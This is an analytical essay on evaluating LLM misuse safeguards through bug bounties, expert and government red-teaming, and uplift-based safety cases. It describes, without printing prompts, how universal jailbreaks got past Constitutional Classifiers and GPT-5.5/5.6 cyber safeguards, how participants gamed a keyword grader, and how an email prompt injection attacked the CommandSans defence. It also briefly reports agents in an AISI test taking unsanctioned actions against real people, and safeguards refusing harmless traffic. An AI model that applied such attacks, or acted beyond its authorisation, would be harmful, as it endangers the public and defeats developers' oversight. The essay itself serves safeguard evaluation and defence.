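There is evidence of such differences. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage version of the successor in a bounty, where participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

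The value of an hour of red-teaming also depends on how many hours the same participant has already spent. Participants who found universal jailbreaks in the older design reported spending 27 hours on average. Someone who gives up after 15 hours may have contributed almost nothing, but those hours count as much in the sum as the last 15 hours of a successful attempt. Based on the cautious total, the average active participant in the first bounty spent about 16 hours.

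Counting people avoids some of these problems. None of the 183 active participants succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed is about 1.6%. At that rate, up to five or six of the demonstration's 339 participants would succeed. The bound assumes that the next group resembles the last one, but not that everyone is equally skilled. However, it gives someone who sent 15 queries as much weight as a full-time bounty hunter.

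A developer should therefore report testing hours by skill level and the longest time any one person spent. It should total the hours from government institutes separately, because their testers usually have more access.

### Access and feedback

Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to participants. They also let each person resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed, and they call this conservative because an ordinary user couldn't accurately judge a technical answer. That reasoning holds for novices, but a trained chemist can judge many answers by reading them, and a real attacker can revise more than once.

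The public demonstration gave participants more help. An automated grader scored their answers as they worked, so they could adjust quickly. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

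Giving red-teamers more access than real attackers would have makes a failure to break the system stronger evidence of robustness. It also makes a successful break weaker evidence of danger. The demonstration proved that a universal jailbreak existed for those classifiers, but it did not measure how long an attacker facing bans and updates would need to find one.

### The harmful tasks

The bounty's ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons varied greatly in difficulty. Only four reports met the half-detail threshold on the hardest question, while more than 30 met it on the easiest.

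A jailbreak had to answer all ten of the bounty's questions to count as universal, so one very hard question could prevent any report from qualifying. FAR.AI's leaderboard required answers to 75% of requests. Nine of the bounty's reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail, so with a lower threshold, several might have qualified instead of none. In its call for testers, Anthropic had said only that a universal jailbreak must answer "a defined number" of questions.

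Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that the goal disappointed him because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still show concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues justify the strict goal by arguing that a non-expert needs reliable help with nearly every step. In their example, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If success required a detailed answer at all ten steps, the attacker's chance would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

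The illustration assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, which the results for individual questions contradict. If an attacker can always get the same six answers and never the same four, they need to find only those four elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. A developer should also settle the questions before the test, state how many answers would amount to serious help, and publish the results for each question, even if only as anonymous counts.

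### The success rubric

Anthropic graded participants' answers against a list of key points, which a language model compiled from the answers of a model without safeguards. Another model counted how many of these points each participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the model without safeguards.

In many of the highest-scoring reports, participants exploited this method by obtaining long or general answers that contained the expected terms but, in the team's view, would not have helped anyone carry out the task. Under a stricter rule that required the full detail of an unprotected model's answer, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

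The grader also wrongly failed some submissions. In the public demonstration, it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a corrected grader. Most participants ran the grader again, but one who believed a wrong failure might have abandoned a working approach.

A keyword count can't show whether instructions work, so subject specialists should read the top-scoring answers and a sample of those just below the threshold. Developers can also replace pass or fail with grades. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks does this with a severity scale, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal.

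The rubric must also specify which part of the system is being tested. One bounty report first appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that an error in its deployment had let participants receive up to 128 tokens, a few dozen words, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The team excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair if the claim is about the classifier, but the report would count as a success against the deployed product, since an attacker doesn't care which component failed.

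### When to stop

If Anthropic had ended its public demonstration after five days, it could have reported about 2,600 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, assuming participants spent the same number of hours each day. They found one within the next two days.

A developer should therefore choose the length of the test beforehand, based on the attacker its claim describes, and report everything that happens during that time. It should also wait for the reviews to finish. The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025) reports in an update of 11 February that Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic announced one two days later.

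Restarting the hour count after each fix is a subtler problem. Suppose the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. After every break, the developer makes a small fix that leaves the rate unchanged and restarts the count, then publishes the first run that reaches 3,000 hours without a break. Each run has only a 5% chance of getting that far, but a developer that keeps restarting will eventually have one. Its report should include the earlier runs and what changed between them.

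### Retesting after fixes

Replaying the attacks that prompted a fix shows whether it blocks them, but only new attempts by people who know about the fix provide evidence about whether it blocks others.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs in this way. They gave participants eight questions and defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that answered more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

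| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The first row is Anthropic's own implementation of the design that had produced no universal jailbreak in the original bounty. Further testing produced four.

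The production version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which makes it far more practical than the prototype. Cunningham and colleagues consider its robustness the strongest of the four. The trend supports this, but the counts are small. Even if the production version were as vulnerable per query as the earlier generation, the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two tests would be split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

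Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, fewer than in the original bounty. Based on hours alone, the upper bound is about 1.7 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, which is higher than the prototype's. The later bounty also had higher prizes, four new questions and sample rubrics for participants. These changes probably made the test harder for the classifiers to pass, but they also mean that a difference between rows may be due to the test as well as the classifiers.

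### CommandSans

A smaller case, about prompt injection rather than misuse, shows what can happen when a developer fixes a defence without bringing the testers back. CommandSans protects AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email. It uses a small model to read whatever the tools return and delete any text that looks like an instruction to an AI.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) first tested its defence on benchmarks. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, a fixed attack succeeded 34.67% of the time without the defence, 5.80% with it, and 3.48% with a retrained version.

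The team then asked experts to attack the original version. Each attempt placed one malicious email in an agent's inbox to try to make the agent leak a summary or send a harmful message. The experts had the source code but not the trained model's weights. They could switch the defence off to see whether an attack worked without it, and after each attempt they saw which passages the defence had deleted.

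The experts found two attack methods that worked, even though only 2.82% of submissions succeeded, a lower rate than on the benchmark. Das and colleagues report about 360 submissions but not how many experts took part or for how long, so readers can't calculate a bound per hour of expert effort.

Retraining blocked one of the two routes, at least for the variants the experts had used. The other still works, and Das and colleagues treat it as a limitation of any defence that looks for instructions, so more training of the same kind may not block it.

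The retrained version scored 1.69% in the expert study, but this figure appears to come from replaying submissions written against the original. It also implies about six successes among some 360 submissions, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the new version blocks every earlier variant of one route and that only one submission used the other. Random variation in the agent's behaviour could explain the difference. The paper reports no new human test of the retrained version, and attackers who had seen that version might have found a third route.

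### The limits of human testing

Human testing is expensive. At the first bounty's $20 per hour, the 19,000 clean hours needed for the eight-week attacker would cost about $375,000 in prizes, not counting staff, graders and model usage. Few developers could repeat that for every model, field and retuned classifier, so routine testing has to be automated. Cunningham and colleagues still conclude that regular human red-teaming must complement synthetic tests, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can fit its defence to a limited set of cases.

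Human tests are also hard to repeat. Participants learn, tell each other what works and may not return, and a developer that reuses its questions gives an advantage to anyone who has seen them. Replacing the questions removes that advantage but makes the results harder to compare. Anthropic's defenses held in its bounty but were broken in its demonstration. The two tests differed in people, questions, feedback, prizes and probably the classifiers, so nobody can attribute the different outcomes to any one of these.

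A human red-team test has limited coverage. Ten questions can't represent every step of every weapons project a claim might include, and people tend to concentrate on what pays or on an approach that has already worked once. A team of five will also be less varied than the crowd in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

Testers also tire, and after 20 hours of refusals someone may keep sending small variations of a failed idea while the usage log records those hours as effort. A developer can reduce this by keeping sessions short, bringing in new people partway through and noting when each tester last tried something new. It should not count hours of repetition towards the total effort.

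Testers who understand both the safeguards and the science are the hardest to find. Most people who can make a nerve agent have never jailbroken a model, and most jailbreakers can't tell whether a plausible procedure would work. Mixed teams help, but there are few suitable specialists, and the developer has to securely handle any dangerous answers the team obtains.

When human red-teamers fail, the result therefore supports a claim only about the conditions tested. The first bounty supports roughly the claim that 183 people, mostly experienced jailbreakers, spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours without getting half-detailed answers to all ten questions from a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. According to The Decoder, Leike concluded from the demonstration that classifiers help but aren't sufficient protection on their own.

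Automated attacks can succeed where human red-teamers rarely do, as UK AISI's did against Constitutional Classifiers. A developer whose human red-teamers find no successful attacks should therefore still run the strongest automated attack it can get against the same version of the system.

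## Using tests by government AI institutes

Government testers combine skilled people with automated attacks, and they usually see more of a developer's safeguards than any other outsider. Most public knowledge of these tests comes from AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began as AI Safety Institutes, so American documents from 2024 use the name US AISI. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI has £360 million in government funding, while CAISI will receive about $10 million this year. Most of the detailed findings on safeguards come from AISI.

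### The 2024 tests

In May 2024, AISI published early safeguard results for five unnamed models from major laboratories. It scored the models' answers for compliance, correctness and completion. Cybersecurity Dive quoted AISI's conclusion that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and that some gave harmful answers even when testers made no special effort to get them.

In November 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined for a limited period before its release. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI used public jailbreaks and some of its own, and could routinely get past the safeguards of the version it tested. The institutes called their findings preliminary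 and cautioned that the results alone could not determine the model's risk, because developers have other ways to prevent misuse.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have added classifiers and monitors, but they show how weak the early safeguards were. Static attacks that anyone could look up were enough to get past them, so testers did not need great skill to get a clear result. The technical report from US AISI (2024) also has appendices on how the institute developed its automated judge and what instructions it gave the judge, so readers could examine what counted as a harmful answer.

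The next joint evaluation, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, was published a month later. It covers the model's capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and software development, but not its safeguards. A developer's statement that a government institute tested its model before release therefore doesn't imply that anyone attacked the safeguards.

### Working inside the safeguards in 2025

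In 2025 both institutes worked on safeguards while Anthropic and OpenAI were still building them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave them several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it had also tested through its bug bounty. The testers had access to models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They could also read descriptions of the architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy, and they saw the classifiers' scores during testing.

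With this access they found universal jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses, but one universal jailbreak revealed a whole class of weakness and led it to restructure the safeguards. The testers also built software that improved attacks automatically, which turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic does not report how many hours the testers spent or how many attempts they made, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. But with more access, and on other versions of the same defence, the government testers found universal jailbreaks, which the bounty's participants had failed to do in 3,000 hours.

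OpenAI's work with AISI began in May 2025 and ran through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf, and GPT-5. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and the chain of thought of its internal monitors, and that it switched off account bans for the testers. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected its policy enforcement, or trained its classifiers further.

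Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content through without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone or a classifier alone would have missed them.

OpenAI also reports that AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger, which is the most favourable judgement of safeguards from either institute in these accounts. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so AISI thought monitoring would probably catch a malicious person before the attack was ready. However, OpenAI had disabled bans for the test, so it did not show whether they would have stopped such a person in time.

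CAISI's main contribution to the OpenAI work was finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, which is hijacking rather than misuse by the user. Its experts first believed that the flaws were useless to an attacker, and would have recorded both as harmless if they had stopped testing then. Further analysis produced an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

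The institutes published few details of these tests. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a short statement from CAISI (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for the details. The public account of how well the safeguards worked therefore comes from the companies that built them.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. AISI says it has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023, but that total covers all of its research, including work on capabilities, not just its attempts to jailbreak systems.

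AISI also compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop something similar.

Davies gives other times from the same team, which show how much the figure depends on what the tester compares.

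| What differs between the two tests | Quicker break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Topic, on one model (other harmful requests against biological misuse) | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Developer, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

On a single model, moving from biology to a less defended topic cut the time about thirtyfold, nearly as much as the gain between the two systems. AISI says that safeguard progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and topics are measured. It attributes the gains mainly to companies' spending and effort on particular defences. Data from a public attack competition showed almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A developer therefore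 can't argue that its new model must be harder to jailbreak because it is more capable.

The UK government described the change from minutes to hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The data don't support a claim that strong, because AISI reports only one time for each of two systems and doesn't name them or say that one developer made both.

One measured time per system is also a very small sample. Suppose a skilled team would break each system at a constant average rate, so the time to a jailbreak varies randomly around an average. If we divide each observed time by the average for its system, the ratio of the two results will lie between 1/39 and 39 in 95% of cases. The observed ratio is 42 (420 minutes against 10), so a 95% interval for the ratio of the averages runs from about 1.1 to about 1,600. The data are just enough to conclude that the later system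 was harder to break, but not that it was 40 times harder.

The two times also measure different work, because the ten minutes went to finding and applying a method that someone else had invented and the seven hours went to inventing one. A published jailbreak for the later system might have cut the second time to minutes too, so the time an expert needs to invent a jailbreak doesn't show how long someone else would need to copy it.

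Davies says his team at AISI develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. An hour of expert work in late 2025 may therefore accomplish more than an hour in 2024. If so, the time it takes to break a model understates how much the safeguards improved. Davies calls this time a rough metric and says his team is working on better ones.

### GPT-5.5 and the fix that AISI couldn't check

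In 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that the jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query the company had provided, including in multi-turn agentic use. The seven hours in the *Trends Report* were for biology, the best-defended field, and for a different model, so the two figures don't show that safeguards got slightly worse.

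OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to test had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked. The public evidence is therefore that an earlier configuration was broken in six hours. AISI has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that the final one would have resisted attack.

A reader of the same card could easily miss this gap because OpenAI also writes that its final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test. Even for those campaigns, the result covers only jailbreaks that testers had already found.

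The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in two of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the task would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model failed a second simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. Still, these results suggest that a cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could be much more useful to an attacker than one of an older model, even if both took the same time to find.

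### Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is the best available case for comparing an institute's findings with automated results, because several groups attacked its safeguards within about two months. OpenAI ran its own automated search, AISI and four private firms tested the system before launch, and FAR.AI ran its standard suite of attacks that recombine public methods after launch.

| | OpenAI's automated search | Private firms | AISI | FAR.AI |
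|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before launch | From 3 June 2026, for over a month | Several rounds before launch | Mid-July 2026 |
| Access | The developer's own | Classifier labels and the safety reasoner's chain of thought | The same, plus the exact wording of the policy | Ordinary programming interface |
| What counted as success | Share of CyberGym tasks solved despite all safeguards | Forbidden output on several examples, then longer cyber tasks | A universal jailbreak, with no threshold given | Harmful answers to over 75% of a field's requests |
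| Effort | Over 700,000 GPU hours | More than a month of testing | Often hours per jailbreak | 1,500 combinations of known methods |
| Result | Best attack solved 10% of tasks, then 0% after fixes | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreak |

A GPU hour is an hour of work by one of the specialised chips that run AI models, and OpenAI counts in hours on Nvidia's A100 chip. OpenAI tried several kinds of automated search and tested the strongest universal jailbreak on CyberGym's cybersecurity tasks. Each task can take hundreds of steps, and the safeguards can block the model at any of them. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking on, the rate under the jailbreak fell to 10.0%. After OpenAI used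 this result to strengthen its safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks under the same attack.

The automated search therefore found a universal jailbreak, at least as OpenAI uses the term. The 0% measures how well the fixes blocked one known attack. Only a new search after the fixes would be evidence that the strengthened system had no similar weakness, and OpenAI does not state how many of the 700,000 hours, if any, it spent on one.

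AISI's jailbreaks appear to have been more powerful. OpenAI says that some allowed long agentic tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether these benchmarks were run with the safeguards on. If they were, AISI did far better than the attack that solved 10% of tasks. OpenAI also gives no success rate for AISI's jailbreaks.

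#### Did they test the same system?

FAR.AI tested the version available to customers in mid-July, after OpenAI had responded to AISI's reports, so its target may well have been stronger than any version AISI broke. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It says it took this conservative approach while it continues to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks, and acknowledges that this can inconvenience harmless users.

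There are two reasons to doubt that the improvements closed the gap. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, so earlier fixes had not been enough to stop the next attempt. It also expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The people who made this forecast had just spent weeks attacking the system, but AISI has not published a test of the launched version that would confirm it.

The sequence also affects the comparison with OpenAI's automated search. OpenAI does not say which version each search attacked, so readers cannot conclude that the automated search tested the same system as AISI and missed what the experts found.

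#### How much did access help?

AISI could see why an attempt had failed, while a criminal would see only a refusal. In the 2025 work, OpenAI argued that this kind of access let AISI find some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to discover. The same argument probably applies to GPT-5.6, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Access can't fully explain the difference in reported results, because the four private firms had nearly the same access as AISI. OpenAI's descriptions differ only in that AISI's access included the exact policy wording. The firms also reported problems, which OpenAI says it fixed, but it doesn't say how many were universal jailbreaks or how long they took to find. Without those figures, we can't tell whether AISI was more skilled than the firms or OpenAI disclosed more about AISI's results.

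OpenAI also doesn't say whether it suspended account bans for AISI's work on GPT-5.6, as it had in 2025. If it did, the hours AISI needed don't account for the bans an ordinary attacker would have faced.

#### Did they mean the same thing by "universal jailbreak"?

The definitions of a universal jailbreak differ enough that the same attack can meet one and not another. An attack that solved 10% of CyberGym tasks counted as a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's search, but FAR.AI's 75% bar would have excluded an attack that succeeded on only one request in ten.

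The units also differ. FAR.AI scored answers to single requests, but a CyberGym task may require the attack to keep working for hundreds of steps. An attack could do well on one measure and badly on the other. OpenAI gives no threshold for the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks that AISI found. AISI's *Trends Report* describes a strong universal jailbreak as one that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as an unprotected model would, which is a stricter standard for the answers than either of the other definitions sets.

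#### Where did the safeguards fail?

OpenAI reports AISI's GPT-5.6 findings only for cybersecurity, so they don't show whether the model's biological safeguards held or failed. OpenAI's own tests suggest that cybersecurity was the weaker field. On deliberately difficult test sets, its monitors flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases, although the two sets may not be equally hard.

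FAR.AI's suite included cybersecurity and found no universal jailbreak there, so the difference in field can't account for its disagreement with AISI.

#### What the comparison supports

The results are compatible because the tests differed in version, access and definition, and FAR.AI's clean result still covers only people who recombine published methods. If AISI is right that similar jailbreaks remain, a suite of 1,500 automated attacks found nothing on Sol even though a universal jailbreak existed.

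The same limit applies to the price of more than $14,000 that FAR.AI gives for Sol in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. This is not a minimum price for breaking Sol by any method. AISI often needed only hours, and at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $5,000. That sum leaves out the years of practice and inside information that AISI's experts had.

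OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours of search are also a poor guide to robustness, because they measure only how much compute the company used. To learn whether its software finds what skilled attackers find, OpenAI could freeze one version of the safeguards, have the software and AISI attack it separately, and compare the share of CyberGym tasks each solves. If AISI also attacked from ordinary accounts subject to bans, the test would show how much its privileged access had helped.

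### Findings on later models

UK AISI's list of red-team posts, which runs to 23 November 2026, has no entry on jailbreaking a model newer than GPT-5.6. The institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra in September, but it concerned attacks the model launched without authorisation in simulations, not users getting past its safeguards.

Other recent work by the institutes measures capability. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the cybersecurity capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's underlying cyber ability. Such a test doesn't measure whether the classifiers would have prevented misuse.

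The GPT-5.6 findings are still a good reason to doubt claims that a newer model's cyber safeguards are robust, until someone with comparable skill has tested those safeguards.

### What institutes can see that others can't

Government AI institutes' most useful privilege may be access to models without safeguards. Testers need to know whether a jailbroken answer is as good as the model could have given without safeguards. An outsider can only guess, but an institute can put the same request to both versions and compare the answers. Anthropic says that the unprotected versions also let testers score harmful answers more precisely.

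Institutes can also test layers one at a time. In 2025, OpenAI disabled some of its safeguards for AISI so that the team could examine each component. Testing each layer separately shows whether several layers caught a failed jailbreak or only one did, which is important for estimating how well the whole system will resist a new attack.

The institutes can bring together jailbreaking and scientific expertise, a combination that developers find hard to recruit. AISI's team for the OpenAI work included specialists in both red-teaming and biosecurity. In the o1 evaluation, US AISI had help from the National Security Agency on cyber and from National Institutes of Health experts on biology.

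AISI repeatedly tests products from several developers, so the same team can compare their systems. No developer can make this comparison with its competitors' unreleased safeguards. AISI also met OpenAI's staff about once a week during the 2025 work, so its testers could build on what they had learned. Anthropic considers such sustained work better than a single evaluation at uncovering complex vulnerabilities.

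### What weakens their evidence

All this work depends on developers volunteering access, and they can decide which models to share, how early, and with which institute. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the list of malicious queries. That is sensible, since the company knows its own policy, but the test covered only the harms OpenAI had thought to include. AISI's statement that it has broken every system also applies only to the systems it tested, and a developer with weak safeguards has little reason to volunteer for a thorough test.

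Deep access also creates risks that may make developers more reluctant to grant it. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers who work with unprotected models need strong containment, and AISI has since announced changes to its own containment.

An institute's relationship with developers can also affect its independence. AISI describes its purpose as informing governments and helping developers to strengthen their systems. An institute that spends months helping to repair a safeguard is no longer a complete outsider when it judges the result, and it may hesitate to publish something that would lose it future access. There is no published evidence that this has happened, and OpenAI published AISI's GPT-5.6 findings even though they were unflattering to the company.

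Unpublished methods are a more immediate problem. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, and the *Trends Report* does not name the systems in its comparisons. But AISI could safely publish much more, including how many people worked on each system, how long each of them spent, what share of requests a jailbreak had to unlock and how often the judge was wrong. This information would let readers compare two of its tests. At present, they cannot tell whether "six hours" means one expert's work or a team's combined hours.

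The institutes also use different methods. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between AISI and CAISI, and that some critics think the tests can't be a basis for declaring a model safe or unsafe. This lack of standardisation somewhat weakens comparisons between institutes. It matters much less when an institute finds a universal jailbreak, because one working example proves that the jailbreak exists, whatever method produced it.

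Privileged access would make a failed attack stronger evidence of robustness, but AISI has reported no system that it failed to break. Its results are therefore useful for showing how much effort each successful attack took. The privileged access makes it hard to infer from this how much effort a real attacker would need.

A published count of moderation flags would help convert an expert's testing time into the time a real attacker would need. To use invented figures, suppose that developing a jailbreak sets off 600 flags, that the developer bans an account after 30 flags, and that an attacker needs two hours to get a new account. The attacker would use up 20 accounts and spend 40 hours replacing them, far more than the seven hours an expert might need for the jailbreak itself. In 2025, AISI and OpenAI reported only that there were a large number of flags. A developer relying on this calculation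 would also have to show that its bans work as quickly as it assumes, and that an attacker can't avoid most of the flags by practising on another developer's model.

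## Building the safety case and deciding who must prove what

To decide whether to release a model that took an expert seven hours to jailbreak, a developer also needs to know how many people want to misuse it, how long they would keep trying and how much harm they could do. Clymer and colleagues connect these questions in their example safety case. Three of them work at AISI, and the case follows AISI's five recommended steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough.

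The developer in the example wants to show that its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected yearly harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold *T*. Its tests have shown that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that the assistant lacks the capability to help with this misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls that argument an inability safety case.

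### From red-team hours to a cost curve

Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project. The staff who build the safeguards never see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and wording, and a grader scores each result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This gives one curve per red-teamer, relating the hours spent to the number of requests answered.

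The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies red-teamers when it would have banned them but does not ban them, and the developer adds a time penalty based on its separate test of identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested.

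How the attacker's effort grows with the number of answers needed is important. Suppose a project needs 180 answers. If each one takes 80 minutes of jailbreaking, the attacker spends 240 hours, or 30 eight-hour days. If a universal jailbreak takes 70 hours to find and then works every time, the attacker spends about nine days, whether the project needs 180 answers or 1,000.

### The uplift model

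Clymer and colleagues' uplift model turns this curve into an estimate of harm. The expected harm per year in a given scenario is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with no assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's formula for the no-assistant case contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a misprint.)

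Red-teaming enters through one equation:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. *E*(*r*) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. The equation means that a novice with the safeguarded model reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) days later, though some novices give up in the meantime.

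In an invented example, 40 people a year attempt a project. Eight would keep going for at least 60 days, and two of those for at least 90. With an unprotected model, 60 days is enough to get all 180 answers, which gives a 5% chance of success. Someone who lasts at least 60 days but doesn't get all the answers, with or without an assistant, has a 0.5% chance, and anyone who stops sooner has none.

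| Scenario | Day of the 180th answer | People who get there | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | 0.04 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Safeguards that need a new jailbreak for each answer | 90 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Safeguards with a universal jailbreak that takes 70 hours to find | 69 | 6 (assumed) | 0.31 | 0.27 |

If the threshold were one extra success every ten years, the developer could release the assistant in the third row but not the one in the fourth.

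The model has seven inputs, and only *E*(*r*) comes from attacking the safeguards. Threat specialists estimate four of the others, and tests of the AI system's dangerous capabilities provide the remaining two. Even a perfect automated test would therefore leave most of the estimate dependent on other evidence.

The capability tests require access to a model without safeguards. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, asks developers for both this kind of model and one close to what customers will get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish results for both. If they publish only the results with safeguards, readers can't tell whether a model gave little harmful help because its safeguards worked or because it lacked the capability to give more.

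Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They concede that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative. One of the six is that attempts are independent, which stops being true as soon as attackers share a jailbreak.

### A hundred would-be misusers

A simpler invented example shows how attackers' patience affects how many of them a safeguard stops. Of 100 people who would like to misuse a model, 90 give up after one hour of trying to get past the safeguards, nine after 20 hours and one after 200 hours. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break stops none of them, one that takes seven hours stops 90, and one that takes 70 hours stops 99.

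Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it, and then all 100 may get through. The last column of the table assumes that each person who gets through alone has a 10% chance of sharing the jailbreak, and that if they do, everyone else uses it before the developer blocks it.

| Time needed to break the safeguard | People who get through alone | Average number who get through with sharing |
|---|---|---|
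| 10 minutes | 100 | 100 |
| 7 hours | 10 | 69 |
| 70 hours | 1 | 11 |

The longer time still helps, partly because fewer people have a jailbreak to share. But the last column leaves out hobbyists and researchers, who may publish a jailbreak without wanting to misuse the model. The 11 in the bottom row would also fall to two if the chance of sharing were 1% instead of 10%, and nobody knows the real chance.

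The result also depends heavily on when people quit. In this example, a safeguard that takes two hours to break stops the same number of people as one that takes 19 hours, while one that takes 21 hours stops nine more. Real attackers' quitting times would be spread more evenly, but nobody has measured the distribution. Clymer and colleagues use expert surveys to estimate it.

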